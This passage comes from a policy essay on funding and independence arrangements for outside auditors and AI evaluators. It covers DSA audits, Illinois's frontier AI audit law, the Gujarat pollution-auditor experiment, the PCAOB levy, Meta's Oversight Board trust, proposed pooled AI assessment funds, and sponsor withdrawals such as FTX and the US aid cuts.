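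X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law, and replaced FTI with BDO for the second round. BDO, a member of the industry group, followed the group's policy of giving no conclusion on matters under investigation. KPMG's analysis records no negative opinions for X on any individual obligation that year, though BDO gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. Some of the fall in negative opinions across all platforms therefore came from X's change of auditor.

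X may have had other reasons to switch, such as price, and the law doesn't require a platform to keep the same auditor. But the duty worked much as it did in the hypothetical $2 million audit. X still had to pay for an audit, FTI lost the client, and the public lost FTI's findings for later years.

Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would threaten adults' privacy and drive users to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and found the site non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. Pornhub had kept FTI as its auditor after the first adverse finding.

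Wikipedia received no negative audit opinions in the first round and the highest share of them in the second. According to Albert, only X and AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, changed auditors between those rounds, so the same auditor must have become much harsher towards Wikipedia. Wikipedia's owner is a non-profit that probably buys little else from accounting firms, which may have made it easier for the auditor to be harsh.

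The third round of audits also covers fact-checking. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, by KPMG staff, explains that the round includes the EU's code on disinformation and, with it, platforms' promises to fact-checkers. Platforms join the code voluntarily, so Meta could avoid this part of the audit by leaving. An audit can also only establish whether Meta kept its promises, which may be too modest to replace a contract.

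OpenAI will soon have to hire a DSA auditor as well. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and its duties under the act apply from January 2027, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. It is not yet clear how far the audits will cover conversations that involve no search.

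### What Illinois requires of labs

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of labs when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The duty starts on 1 January 2028. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the most capable models.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the lab chooses the auditor and may pay it, but may not make any payment depend on the result. Neither the lab nor the auditor may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define this term, but since the Act allows fees, the term presumably means shares, loans and similar stakes. An evaluator that held shares in AI companies, as Epoch AI might under its investment policy, could be ineligible to audit some labs. But an auditor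 could get all its income from one lab, sell that lab consulting or software, and audit it for twenty years without breaking any rule in the audit section.

The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the lab publishes. The lab can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can forbid notes. The auditor's report must describe any significant failure to comply with the Act, assess the lab's internal controls, and list the staff involved and their conflicts of interest. The lab then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It may redact trade secrets and information that could threaten security, but must explain its redactions as far as it safely can. State officials also receive a redacted copy.

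These terms give an auditor a firmer position than METR had in its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI could withhold approval. An Illinois lab can't suppress the whole report or quietly withdraw after reading it. But the right to redact trade secrets could still lead to disputes like the one over Anthropic's November assessment.

The larger weakness is that each lab writes the standard it is audited against. The Act requires a lab to write a safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, and to follow it. The auditor checks whether the lab has done so. A lab with an undemanding framework could pass easily, much as Facebook could meet its own definition of "frequently". A strict auditor could recommend better compliance procedures, but the Act gives it no power to demand a lower threshold for danger.

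Penalties are modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts them at up to $1 million, rising to $3 million, which is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. But a lab probably couldn't skip the audit quietly, because outsiders would notice that it hadn't published a report. A lab may instead comply with a federal law, but only if that law requires audits at least roughly as strict.

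### Other AI rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large labs to publish safety frameworks, but neither requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California also requires labs to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but a lab can comply by reporting that none did. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

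The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for outside evaluation of models rather than audits of whole companies. The code is voluntary, and labs may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A lab that signs must appoint qualified independent evaluators for its riskiest models, with two exceptions. It can skip the evaluation if the new model is similar to or safer than one already found acceptably safe. It can also skip it if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

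The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines independence much more strictly than Illinois does. An independent evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the lab and be free from its control in reaching conclusions. The chapter sets no percentage for financial dependence and no rule on who pays. Labs must give evaluators enough computing, staffing and time, with a suggested minimum of 20 business days for most tests, so some payment seems compatible with the definition. An evaluator that earned 60% of its income from one lab would probably not qualify, though it could still audit that lab in Illinois.

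"Operational dependence" is harder to interpret. If needing a lab's models counted as dependence, METR and almost every other evaluator would fail the test, and a lab could use the second exception to go without an outside evaluator. The term probably means something narrower, because the code requires labs to give evaluators access to their models, but the European AI Office could clarify this by publishing examples.

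| | Outside check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Main rules on independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American listed companies | Yearly audit of accounts | Independent directors | The company | Little consulting; lead partners change after five years; public inspections |
| Digital Services Act | Yearly audit | The platform | The platform | No fees tied to results; limits on related work; ten-year limit |
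| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | The lab | The lab may pay | No fees tied to results; no financial interest in each other |
| EU AI code (voluntary) | Evaluation of riskier models | The lab | Not specified | No financial, operational or management dependence |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | None required | The lab, if it wants one | Not specified | None for auditors |

### Making it harder to switch

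All of these arrangements let the company choose its checker, and X's case shows how useful that choice can be to the company. American securities rules offer a partial remedy. A listed company that changes auditors must announce the change within four business days and disclose any serious disagreements with the old auditor from the past two years. The old auditor then states in a public letter whether it agrees with that account. The company can still switch auditors, but investors learn about the disagreement. The Illinois audit provisions have no such rule, and legislators could add one before 2028 at very little cost.

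Besides standard contract terms, Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between labs and audit firms. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting board, that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. A regulator could go further and assign auditors at random, so that labs couldn't abuse the power to choose their own.

A regulator that oversees auditors might find it hard to use its strongest penalty, closing a firm. After Andersen closed, only four firms could audit the largest companies. When American prosecutors pursued KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled without a conviction, partly because they feared losing another firm. If only three evaluators could audit a lab in 2028, a regulator would hesitate to close one of them.

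Scarcity could also make evaluators harder to replace. A lab that dismissed METR or Apollo Research today would find few others with equivalent skill. But Illinois allows an auditor to hire contractors for technical expertise and requires it to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Both provisions suit the large accounting firms. If those firms enter the market before 2028, as they did for DSA audits, labs will have more choice, including firms that already audit their accounts or advise them on tax.

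## Levies, pooled funds and trusts

When X dropped FTI Consulting after a critical audit, European law required it to hire another auditor but let it choose which one. Under some arrangements, the industry still pays but the company does not make that choice. A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry to fund its oversight. A pooled fund holds money from several payers, and a separate body chooses the checkers and pays them from the fund. A trust holds money that a company has permanently given away, and its trustees may spend it only on a stated purpose, such as reviewing the company's decisions.

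Under any of these arrangements, a company can't punish a critical checker by withholding its fee. But somebody else decides who gets the work and how much money is available, and they may have their own interests.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that this choice affects what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

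Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

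The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a modest profit.
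- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges could not audit the plants themselves, so they had no business to win by being lenient.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

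Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant. Most of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured particulates, 59% of readings were over the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The difference therefore can't be due simply to more honest firms joining the new system. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

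Emissions fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The 0.21 estimate also depends heavily on a few control plants with very high readings, and it fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about reports than about emissions.

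It is hard to say which part of the new system caused its effects, because every plant in it got all the parts at once and 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency even with some repeat measurements. An auditor could also take a bribe on top of the higher fee if nobody repeated the measurements. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for its effect. But all those plants got the new terms at the same time, so something else that changed then could have contributed.

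### Copying the experiment for AI

A government that copied only the central pool might get little of the benefit. It would also need to assign the evaluators and have someone check their work. These checks need not cost much. If an audit costs $1 million and a second team repeats one in five at the same price, the average cost per audit rises to $1.2 million.

But an evaluation is harder to repeat than a pollution reading. Two competent teams using the same equipment should find similar amounts of dust in a chimney. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored cheating, so two honest evaluators could publish very different figures. A second team could more easily confirm that the first had run the tests it described, read the documents it cited and counted its results correctly.

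Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of evaluators. Thirty-four audit firms took part in the second year in Gujarat. If only three evaluators could audit a lab, the lab would soon know all of them well, and each would expect to be assigned to it again.

The plants did not pay into the central pool, because the researchers had raised the money for the study. The experiment shows that auditors behave differently when the audited company neither chooses nor pays them. It can't show whether an industry would keep paying for such auditors year after year. Institutions that have depended on industry money for longer are more useful evidence on that question.

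### The levy for the American audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, has a similar role to the engineering colleges in Gujarat. A levy funds its inspectors, who check auditors' work, but American listed companies still choose and pay the auditors.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) draws up a budget each year and sets a fee to cover it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, must approve both. The PCAOB then divides the fee among listed companies and registered brokers and dealers, as the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains. In 2026 listed companies owe $280.3 million and brokers and dealers $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic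 Move*. A company annoyed by an inspection of its auditor can't refuse to pay its share, and even if it could, the PCAOB would lose only one of its thousands of payers.

The levy protected the PCAOB well from companies but much less well from politicians. The Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* reports that the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill by 215 votes to 214 in May 2025. One provision would have given the PCAOB's duties to the SEC within a year and barred the SEC from collecting the levy. The SEC had set aside up to $100 million for the work, about a quarter of what the PCAOB was spending.

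The provision failed on procedural grounds. Flook (2025) explains in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate* that the Senate can pass budget measures by a simple majority, but its rules keep other policy changes out of such bills. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that abolishing the PCAOB was a policy change and would need 60 votes, which its supporters were very unlikely to get. A differently drafted provision or a larger majority might have abolished both the regulator and its levy.

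The SEC could already choose the people in charge of the PCAOB's inspections and limit their budget. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the SEC appointed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members to the five-seat board. Logothetis is a retired partner of EY, one of the largest firms the PCAOB inspects. New administrations have replaced board members before, and experience at a big firm helps people understand how audits go wrong.

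The PCAOB's budget for 2026 was $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. The *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* says that the board expected to end the year with 817 staff, down from 864, and that it had cut the chair's salary by 52% and those of other members by 42%. The levy fell by more than the budget, from $375.9 million to $306 million. The levy was also subject to automatic federal spending cuts, which required the PCAOB to hold back $20.6 million in 2026, though the $22.8 million it had held back in 2025 became available again.

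*PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a further reduction in November, which puts the 2027 budget about 12% below the 2025 budget. SEC chair Paul Atkins argued for restraint in a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), saying the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies. That is a fair description, and companies that can't refuse the fee have good reason to want somebody to control it.

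The PCAOB's rules and priorities have changed more than its budget. In June 2026 it proposed dropping some of its 2024 quality control rules, including one that required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The same month, Logothetis outlined plans to revamp the inspection programme (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). By late August the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

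Some of these changes may remove duplicated work. It will be hard to tell whether inspections have weakened, because the main evidence is the share of audits that inspectors find deficient, and that share would fall if either audits improved or inspectors checked less carefully.

The levy has proved durable, lasting more than twenty years and surviving a serious attempt to end it. The PCAOB is largely independent of any single company but less independent of the government. It has thousands of payers, but one agency approves the levy's total and appoints the board. If we group sponsors that could leave together, the PCAOB has one sponsor.

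### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, in Boston, has funded research since 1980 on whether air pollution harms people's health. To avoid relying on either industry or government alone, it has taken roughly half of its core budget from the Environmental Protection Agency and half from the world's motor manufacturers.

Car makers had a legal reason to join, because in 1977 Congress had made them responsible for showing that their emission controls did not create unreasonable new health risks. A car maker's own study would have persuaded few people, and the manufacturers distrusted the EPA's science. The institute offered both sides research they could accept. One committee of scientists chooses the studies, and another, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the results. Neither sponsor can stop publication. The institute's first chair was Archibald Cox, whom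 President Nixon had ordered dismissed for pursuing the Watergate tapes.

Its best-known test came in the late 1990s. Two large American studies, one led from Harvard, had found that people in cities with more fine-particle pollution died earlier. In 1997 the EPA used the studies to justify stricter limits, and industry groups demanded the underlying data. The Harvard researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so they gave the data to the institute rather than to their critics. The institute commissioned a new team, led by the Canadian statistician Daniel Krewski, to repeat the analysis and try other methods. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings, and the car makers kept funding the institute.

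The institute's access to data that the researchers would not give to industry is encouraging for anyone who wants labs to share secrets with a jointly funded evaluator. But the institute studies pollution in general and does not judge individual car makers. A finding that fine particles shorten lives counts against power stations, diesel engines and many other sources at once, whereas a finding that one lab's new model deceives its users would damage that lab and might help its competitors. The car makers' tolerance of the institute is therefore only modest evidence that labs would accept a similar body.

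By 2026 the government's half of the money looked less secure than the industry's. The Trump administration proposed cutting the EPA's 2026 budget by more than half, and in July 2025 the agency said it would close its research office. Congress approved a much smaller cut to the agency as a whole, but that did not guarantee any particular grant. If one side leaves, equal funding limits the direct loss to about half, but the loss could grow if the other side had been paying partly because its contribution was matched. Car makers also have less need for trusted science on pollution if the government loses interest in regulating it.

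### Meta's trust for the Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board judges the company's own decisions, so it is closer to an AI evaluator than the Health Effects Institute is. It decides whether Meta was right to remove particular posts or leave them up, and Meta must follow those rulings. It also makes broader recommendations, which Meta may reject.

Meta set up a trust in 2019 to pay for the Oversight Board. Meta can't take the money back, and the trust can spend it only on the Board's work, as the Board explained when Meta made its second contribution.

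| Year | What Meta committed | How long it was meant to last |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | Six years |
| 2022 | $150 million | No date given |
| 2024 | $30 million, or at least $30 million a year for three years | Through 2027 |
| 2026 | $13 million | Through 2028 |

Sources disagree about the 2024 commitment. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) describes one contribution of $30 million, while Reuters reported in May 2026 that Meta had committed to at least $30 million a year. If the Board had been receiving $30 million a year, the latest payment of $13 million for one more year would be a cut of more than half. The payment is also well below the original plan's average of about $22 million a year. The trust may still hold other money, so we cannot infer the Board's 2028 budget from this payment.

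The Board had been under pressure to cut costs for some time. A 2024 Washington Post article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, says that in the previous summer Meta had privately threatened to reduce its support. Staff lost their jobs in the months before the article appeared. Jennifer Broxmeyer, who managed Meta's relationship with the Board, denied that Meta had pressed it to cut jobs and said the company expected to keep funding it. The trust's chair later wrote of "targeted budget cuts".

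On 2 April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop paying after 2028. Its sources said Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly that year and planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) adds that ending all funding was reportedly not Meta's preferred option. Eight weeks later Meta committed the $13 million. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Board co-chair Carozza welcomed the money and said Meta had promised to keep referring difficult cases.

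An irrevocable trust protects the money already in it but can't force the company to add more. In practice, it gives a checker a long notice period. In late May 2026, the Board could expect to operate for about another two years and seven months. Meta's American fact-checkers had about three months, so the Board has much more time to find another sponsor or shrink in an orderly way.

The Board has struggled to find another sponsor. From 2020 its staff approached YouTube, TikTok, Pinterest and other companies, which mostly declined. One person familiar with the talks summarised their answer as "We don't need to be under the microscope." The Board had more success where the law created demand. The Digital Services Act gives European users the right to take disputes with platforms to an outside body, and the Board's trust paid to set up a separate centre for such appeals.

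The trust also can't guarantee that Meta will keep referring cases and policy questions to the Board. Meta could reduce these referrals without breaking any promise about money, and Platformer's sources said it had been sending fewer. The Board would still have cases, because users sent it almost all of the 558,235 appeals it received in 2024, and Meta referred only eight. But it would have fewer chances to advise on questions that Meta itself finds difficult.

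The Board has kept criticising Meta despite all this. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports a rebuke in October over posts about anti-Trump protests and the Brazilian election. Meta blamed technical glitches. The Board issued the rebuke while its funding after 2028 was still undecided, which is some evidence that the trust protects its independence. But the Board may have written more cautiously on other occasions, and outsiders would not know.

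### Two pools for AI

Labs already have one small pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members were then Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined several philanthropists to launch it with more than $10 million. It gives researchers grants for work such as developing better tests of dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't hire auditors for particular labs.

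The fund shows that competing labs can pool money when the amounts are small and the grants don't fund verdicts on named companies. Its history also shows how the separation between payers and checkers can weaken. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund at first, but the Forum later took over its management. A fund that chose auditors for the Forum's members would need a stronger separation between the two.

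Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed such a fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Labs would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, perhaps with help from philanthropists, and an independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors. The non-profit would also set skill and security requirements for assessors and move them to another company after a fixed period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

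The model for the proposal is TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. The insurance probably matters to the comparison, because an owner who joined got something of direct value, while a lab that joined the fund would get an assessor it had not chosen.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to depend less on the companies they audit, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay them. They also recommend that labs, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public analysis of how good the audits are, which would serve some of the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

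The more an audit is meant to show, the stronger the argument for separate payment. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, an auditor mainly examines one system and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the next level, the auditor needs more non-public information and examines the whole company. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels don't exist yet.

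Readers of a lowest-level audit already know that it depends on the company's word, so paying for it from a pool instead of a company fee would remove only one of several reasons for doubt. But an auditor that says a lab has not deceived it is asking for much more trust, which would be hard to give to a firm that the lab had picked and could drop the following year.

### What 0.05% would buy

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which covers long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. They put this spending at $19 billion to $100 billion a year for each top company, so each would contribute $9.5 million to $50 million.

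To compare these sums with the cost of audits, suppose an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest assurance level and $1 million at the next. These are rough assumptions, since very few people have bought or sold a full audit of a lab, and a thorough one at the second level could cost much more.

Capital spending has also grown since the proposal. Early in 2026, Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion that year, Alphabet, which owns Google, planned $175 billion to $185 billion, and Amazon planned about $200 billion. The table uses the middle of each range and rounds the number of audits down.

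| Annual capital spending | 0.05% contribution | Audits at $600,000 | Audits at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19 billion (2025 low figure) | $9.5 million | 15 | 9 |
| $100 billion (2025 high figure) | $50 million | 83 | 50 |
| $125 billion (Meta, 2026) | $62.5 million | 104 | 62 |
| $180 billion (Alphabet, 2026) | $90 million | 150 | 90 |
| $200 billion (Amazon, 2026) | $100 million | 166 | 100 |

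The 2026 rows overstate what the companies would owe, because they include spending on warehouses, ordinary cloud services and other things unrelated to developing general-purpose AI. But if only a tenth of Amazon's spending counted, it would still owe $10 million, enough for ten $1 million audits.

The proposed rate is therefore far higher than one yearly audit would require. A company that spent $19 billion could pay for a $1 million audit with about 0.005% of that spending, a tenth of the proposed rate. Brundage and colleagues, however, recommend reviewing companies again after major releases and serious incidents, with automated monitoring in between. If a lab needed ten reviews a year at $1 million each, the lowest contribution in the table would not quite cover them.

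A bigger problem is how to divide the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented much of their computing from other companies, and rent doesn't normally count as capital spending. A charge on capital spending could therefore collect a lot from Amazon and much less from the two labs whose models most need testing. A charge on all computing spending, owned or rented, would more closely reflect how much computing each company uses.

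A charge on revenue would be simpler to check but would raise little from smaller labs. At 0.05%, a lab with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the Illinois audit law, would contribute $250,000, less than the cheapest audit in this example. Larger companies would have to subsidise its audit, or the fund would need a minimum payment.

### Free-riding, antitrust law and exit

So there is enough money, but each lab has a reason to let the others provide it. Suppose five labs each pay $10 million a year into a voluntary fund. If one leaves, it saves $10 million, while the fund loses only a fifth of its income. If the fund has made customers and governments more confident about AI in general, the lab that left keeps much of that benefit. The other four can reason the same way. The Oversight Board's failure to recruit other platforms suggests this problem could also arise in practice.

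The fund could reduce free-riding, for example by assessing only members' models and publishing a list of members, so that a hospital or an insurer could insist on dealing with labs that belonged. This would work only if enough customers cared about membership. Otherwise, a law could require every lab above a certain size to pay, as American law requires listed companies to pay for the PCAOB.

Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, could cause problems in several places. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid this. Jointly paying for safety tests is unlikely to be a problem in itself. The risk would grow if the labs used the fund to exchange plans for unreleased models, agreed to delay releases or shut out a competitor that wanted to join.

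A fixed fee like the one in the Gujarat experiment could also create a legal problem, because competing labs that jointly decided what to pay evaluators might be illegally fixing the price of the service they buy. The separate body could set the fee without the labs' involvement, or a regulator could set it. The labs might still complain about the cost, but they could not jointly bargain the fee down so far that evaluators had to skip some of the work.

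A voluntary fund also has to expect members to leave, probably when an assessment has gone badly for them. Labs could protect the fund by paying in advance, as Meta did with its trust. If each of the five labs paid three years' contributions, or $30 million, up front with no right to a refund, the fund would start with $150 million and spend $50 million a year. A lab that left after a damaging report in the first year would not reduce the fund's spending until the fourth. It would also have little financial reason to leave early, because it would already have paid.

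Even with its money in a trust, a lab could still refuse to give assessors access to its unreleased models. The agreement would therefore have to require each lab, for as long as its contribution lasted, to accept the assessor the fund chose and provide the necessary models and documents. A lab might prefer a lawsuit to an inspection, so the fund should also be free to announce a refusal immediately.

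## Grants, government budgets and paying customers

A pooled fund for AI evaluators works only if labs join it or a law makes them pay. Foundations, governments and customers can pay for outside checking without needing anything from the labs. But all three have at times stopped paying, usually for reasons unrelated to the quality of the checkers' work.

### Grants after the American aid cuts

Grants replaced Meta as fact-checkers' largest source of revenue in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN). Grants provided an average of 46.2% of members' revenue, barely more than the year before. Almost half the members lost revenue overall, so the higher share doesn't mean that foundations made up for Meta's cuts. Many members may have received less grant money than before while depending on it more.

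Some of the grant money also comes from technology companies. Just over half the members who answered received support from the IFCN in 2025. One of its programmes, the Global Fact Check Fund, began with $13.2 million from Google and YouTube. A fact-checker with a grant from that fund and a contract with Meta had two sponsors in the same industry, even if its accounts listed the money from one of them as a grant.

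In January 2025 the American government stopped most of its foreign aid. Sabet and Abbott (2026), in *The Impact of Ending U.S. International Media Assistance*, estimate that it had been spending between $135 million and $248 million a year on independent media abroad, depending on the measure. Both used to work at USAID, so they aren't neutral, but they interviewed 68 people and surveyed 177 organisations. Their survey covered news media in general rather than fact-checkers. The median recipient of American funding lost about $50,000, or 35% to 40% of its annual revenue, and went from 16 employees to ten. About 30 outlets without American support changed much less.

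The American government gave grantees almost no notice. Donald Trump ordered a 90-day review of foreign aid on 20 January, and four days later the government ordered grantees by memo to stop work. It also withheld payment for work they had already finished. One organisation that passed American money on to local media owed its partners $5 million and had $3 million in the bank. A media support group in Zambia lost more than $400,000 for the year and cut its staff from ten to four, but could not afford the severance pay that local law required. Many grantees waited for the review to end before cutting costs, although the government had already decided to end the programmes.

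Some grantees had grants from USAID, State Department offices and large non-profits such as Internews and IREX, and thought they had several funders. All of this money came from the American government, and all of it stopped.

Some people in fact-checking lost funding from both Meta and USAID. In the Philippines, a USAID programme had worked with Facebook to increase the number of accredited fact-checkers to six and fund them. Francisco reports that Dulamkhorloo Baatar lost income from Meta at the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, which she founded, and from USAID at a second journalism organisation she leads.

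The National Endowment for Democracy, a private foundation, did better than USAID, probably in part because Congress funds it directly. It gave media outlets $51 million in 2022, according to ICIJ's *Foreign aid freeze decimates investigative news outlets internationally* (2025). In February 2025 the Endowment said it could not access its accounts at the Treasury (Michigan Public, 2025). Courts later reversed the administration's attempt to end its funding, and Sabet and Abbott describe the Endowment as a lifeline for several outlets.

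USAID's grantees also went to court, with less success. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, an investigative network, sued over unpaid bills in February 2025, and a judge ordered the government to pay its debts. The Supreme Court let the freeze resume that September. The network had received its money by then, but a year later other organisations said the government still owed them.

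Sabet and Abbott found no mass closure of media outlets. Like the fact-checkers that lost Meta's money, most outlets kept going with fewer staff, lower pay and less coverage.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and large sponsor of AI safety work, went bankrupt in November 2022 after its leaders misused customers' money. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, citing The New York Times, reports that FTX gave or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI-related organisations. Anthropic received $500 million of this, so the others shared a little over $30 million. The staff of FTX's grant-making arm, the Future Fund, resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

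The non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then housed the team that became METR, had received $1.25 million. ARC decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and set it aside to return. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) calls this "a particularly straightforward decision", because ARC had spent little of the money and had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. By 2024 ARC had returned the grant, minus legal and administrative costs.

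Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, was in a much worse position. Its head, Habryka, wrote that Lightcone had already spent its FTX money or committed it in contracts when the fraud became clear. Lightcone ran out of cash in early 2023 and was in debt until around the third quarter. FTX's bankruptcy estate sued to recover the money, and Lightcone settled.

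The settlement reduced Lightcone's later income. The investor Jaan Tallinn and an associated fund provided $1.7 million towards it, partly as an advance on future donations, so Lightcone would receive only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended until the withheld half totalled $1.29 million. Open Philanthropy, another main funder, had also stopped supporting it. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* calculates that, with two of its three main funders gone and half of the third's money repaying a debt, Lightcone had roughly a sixth of its earlier funding left. Its annual budget fell from $8 million to $3 million, and gifts from individuals kept it going. Because the post was an appeal for donations, its claim that people at these funders still thought well of Lightcone's work deserves some caution.

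FTX had bought shares in Anthropic, so Anthropic had no grant to return. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold those shares in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion. A non-profit that has spent a grant on salaries has no comparable asset to offer creditors.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had no money in FTX but still paused most new commitments on AI risk for what it expected to be about a month. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* gives two main reasons. FTX's former grantees would now compete for Open Philanthropy's money, and its own capital had shrunk over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. Much of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, though the post says Meta shares were a smaller part of their wealth than some people assumed. Even so, funding for some AI safety groups depended indirectly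 on Meta's share price more than two years before the company dropped its American fact-checkers.

### Grant length, reserves and several funders

The effect of a withdrawal depends partly on what happens to money the sponsor has already promised.

| Sponsor | How it withdrew | Money already promised |
|---|---|---|
| FTX, 2022 | Went bankrupt within days | Many grants unpaid; some paid grants went back to the estate |
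| Open Philanthropy, 2022 | Paused most new AI grants | Honoured |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Ended support for part of Lightcone's work | Included an exit grant |
| American government, 2025 | Stopped work and payments within days | Withheld, even for finished work |

The 2023 withdrawal was the gentlest. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.96 million in funding over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work the funder would no longer support.

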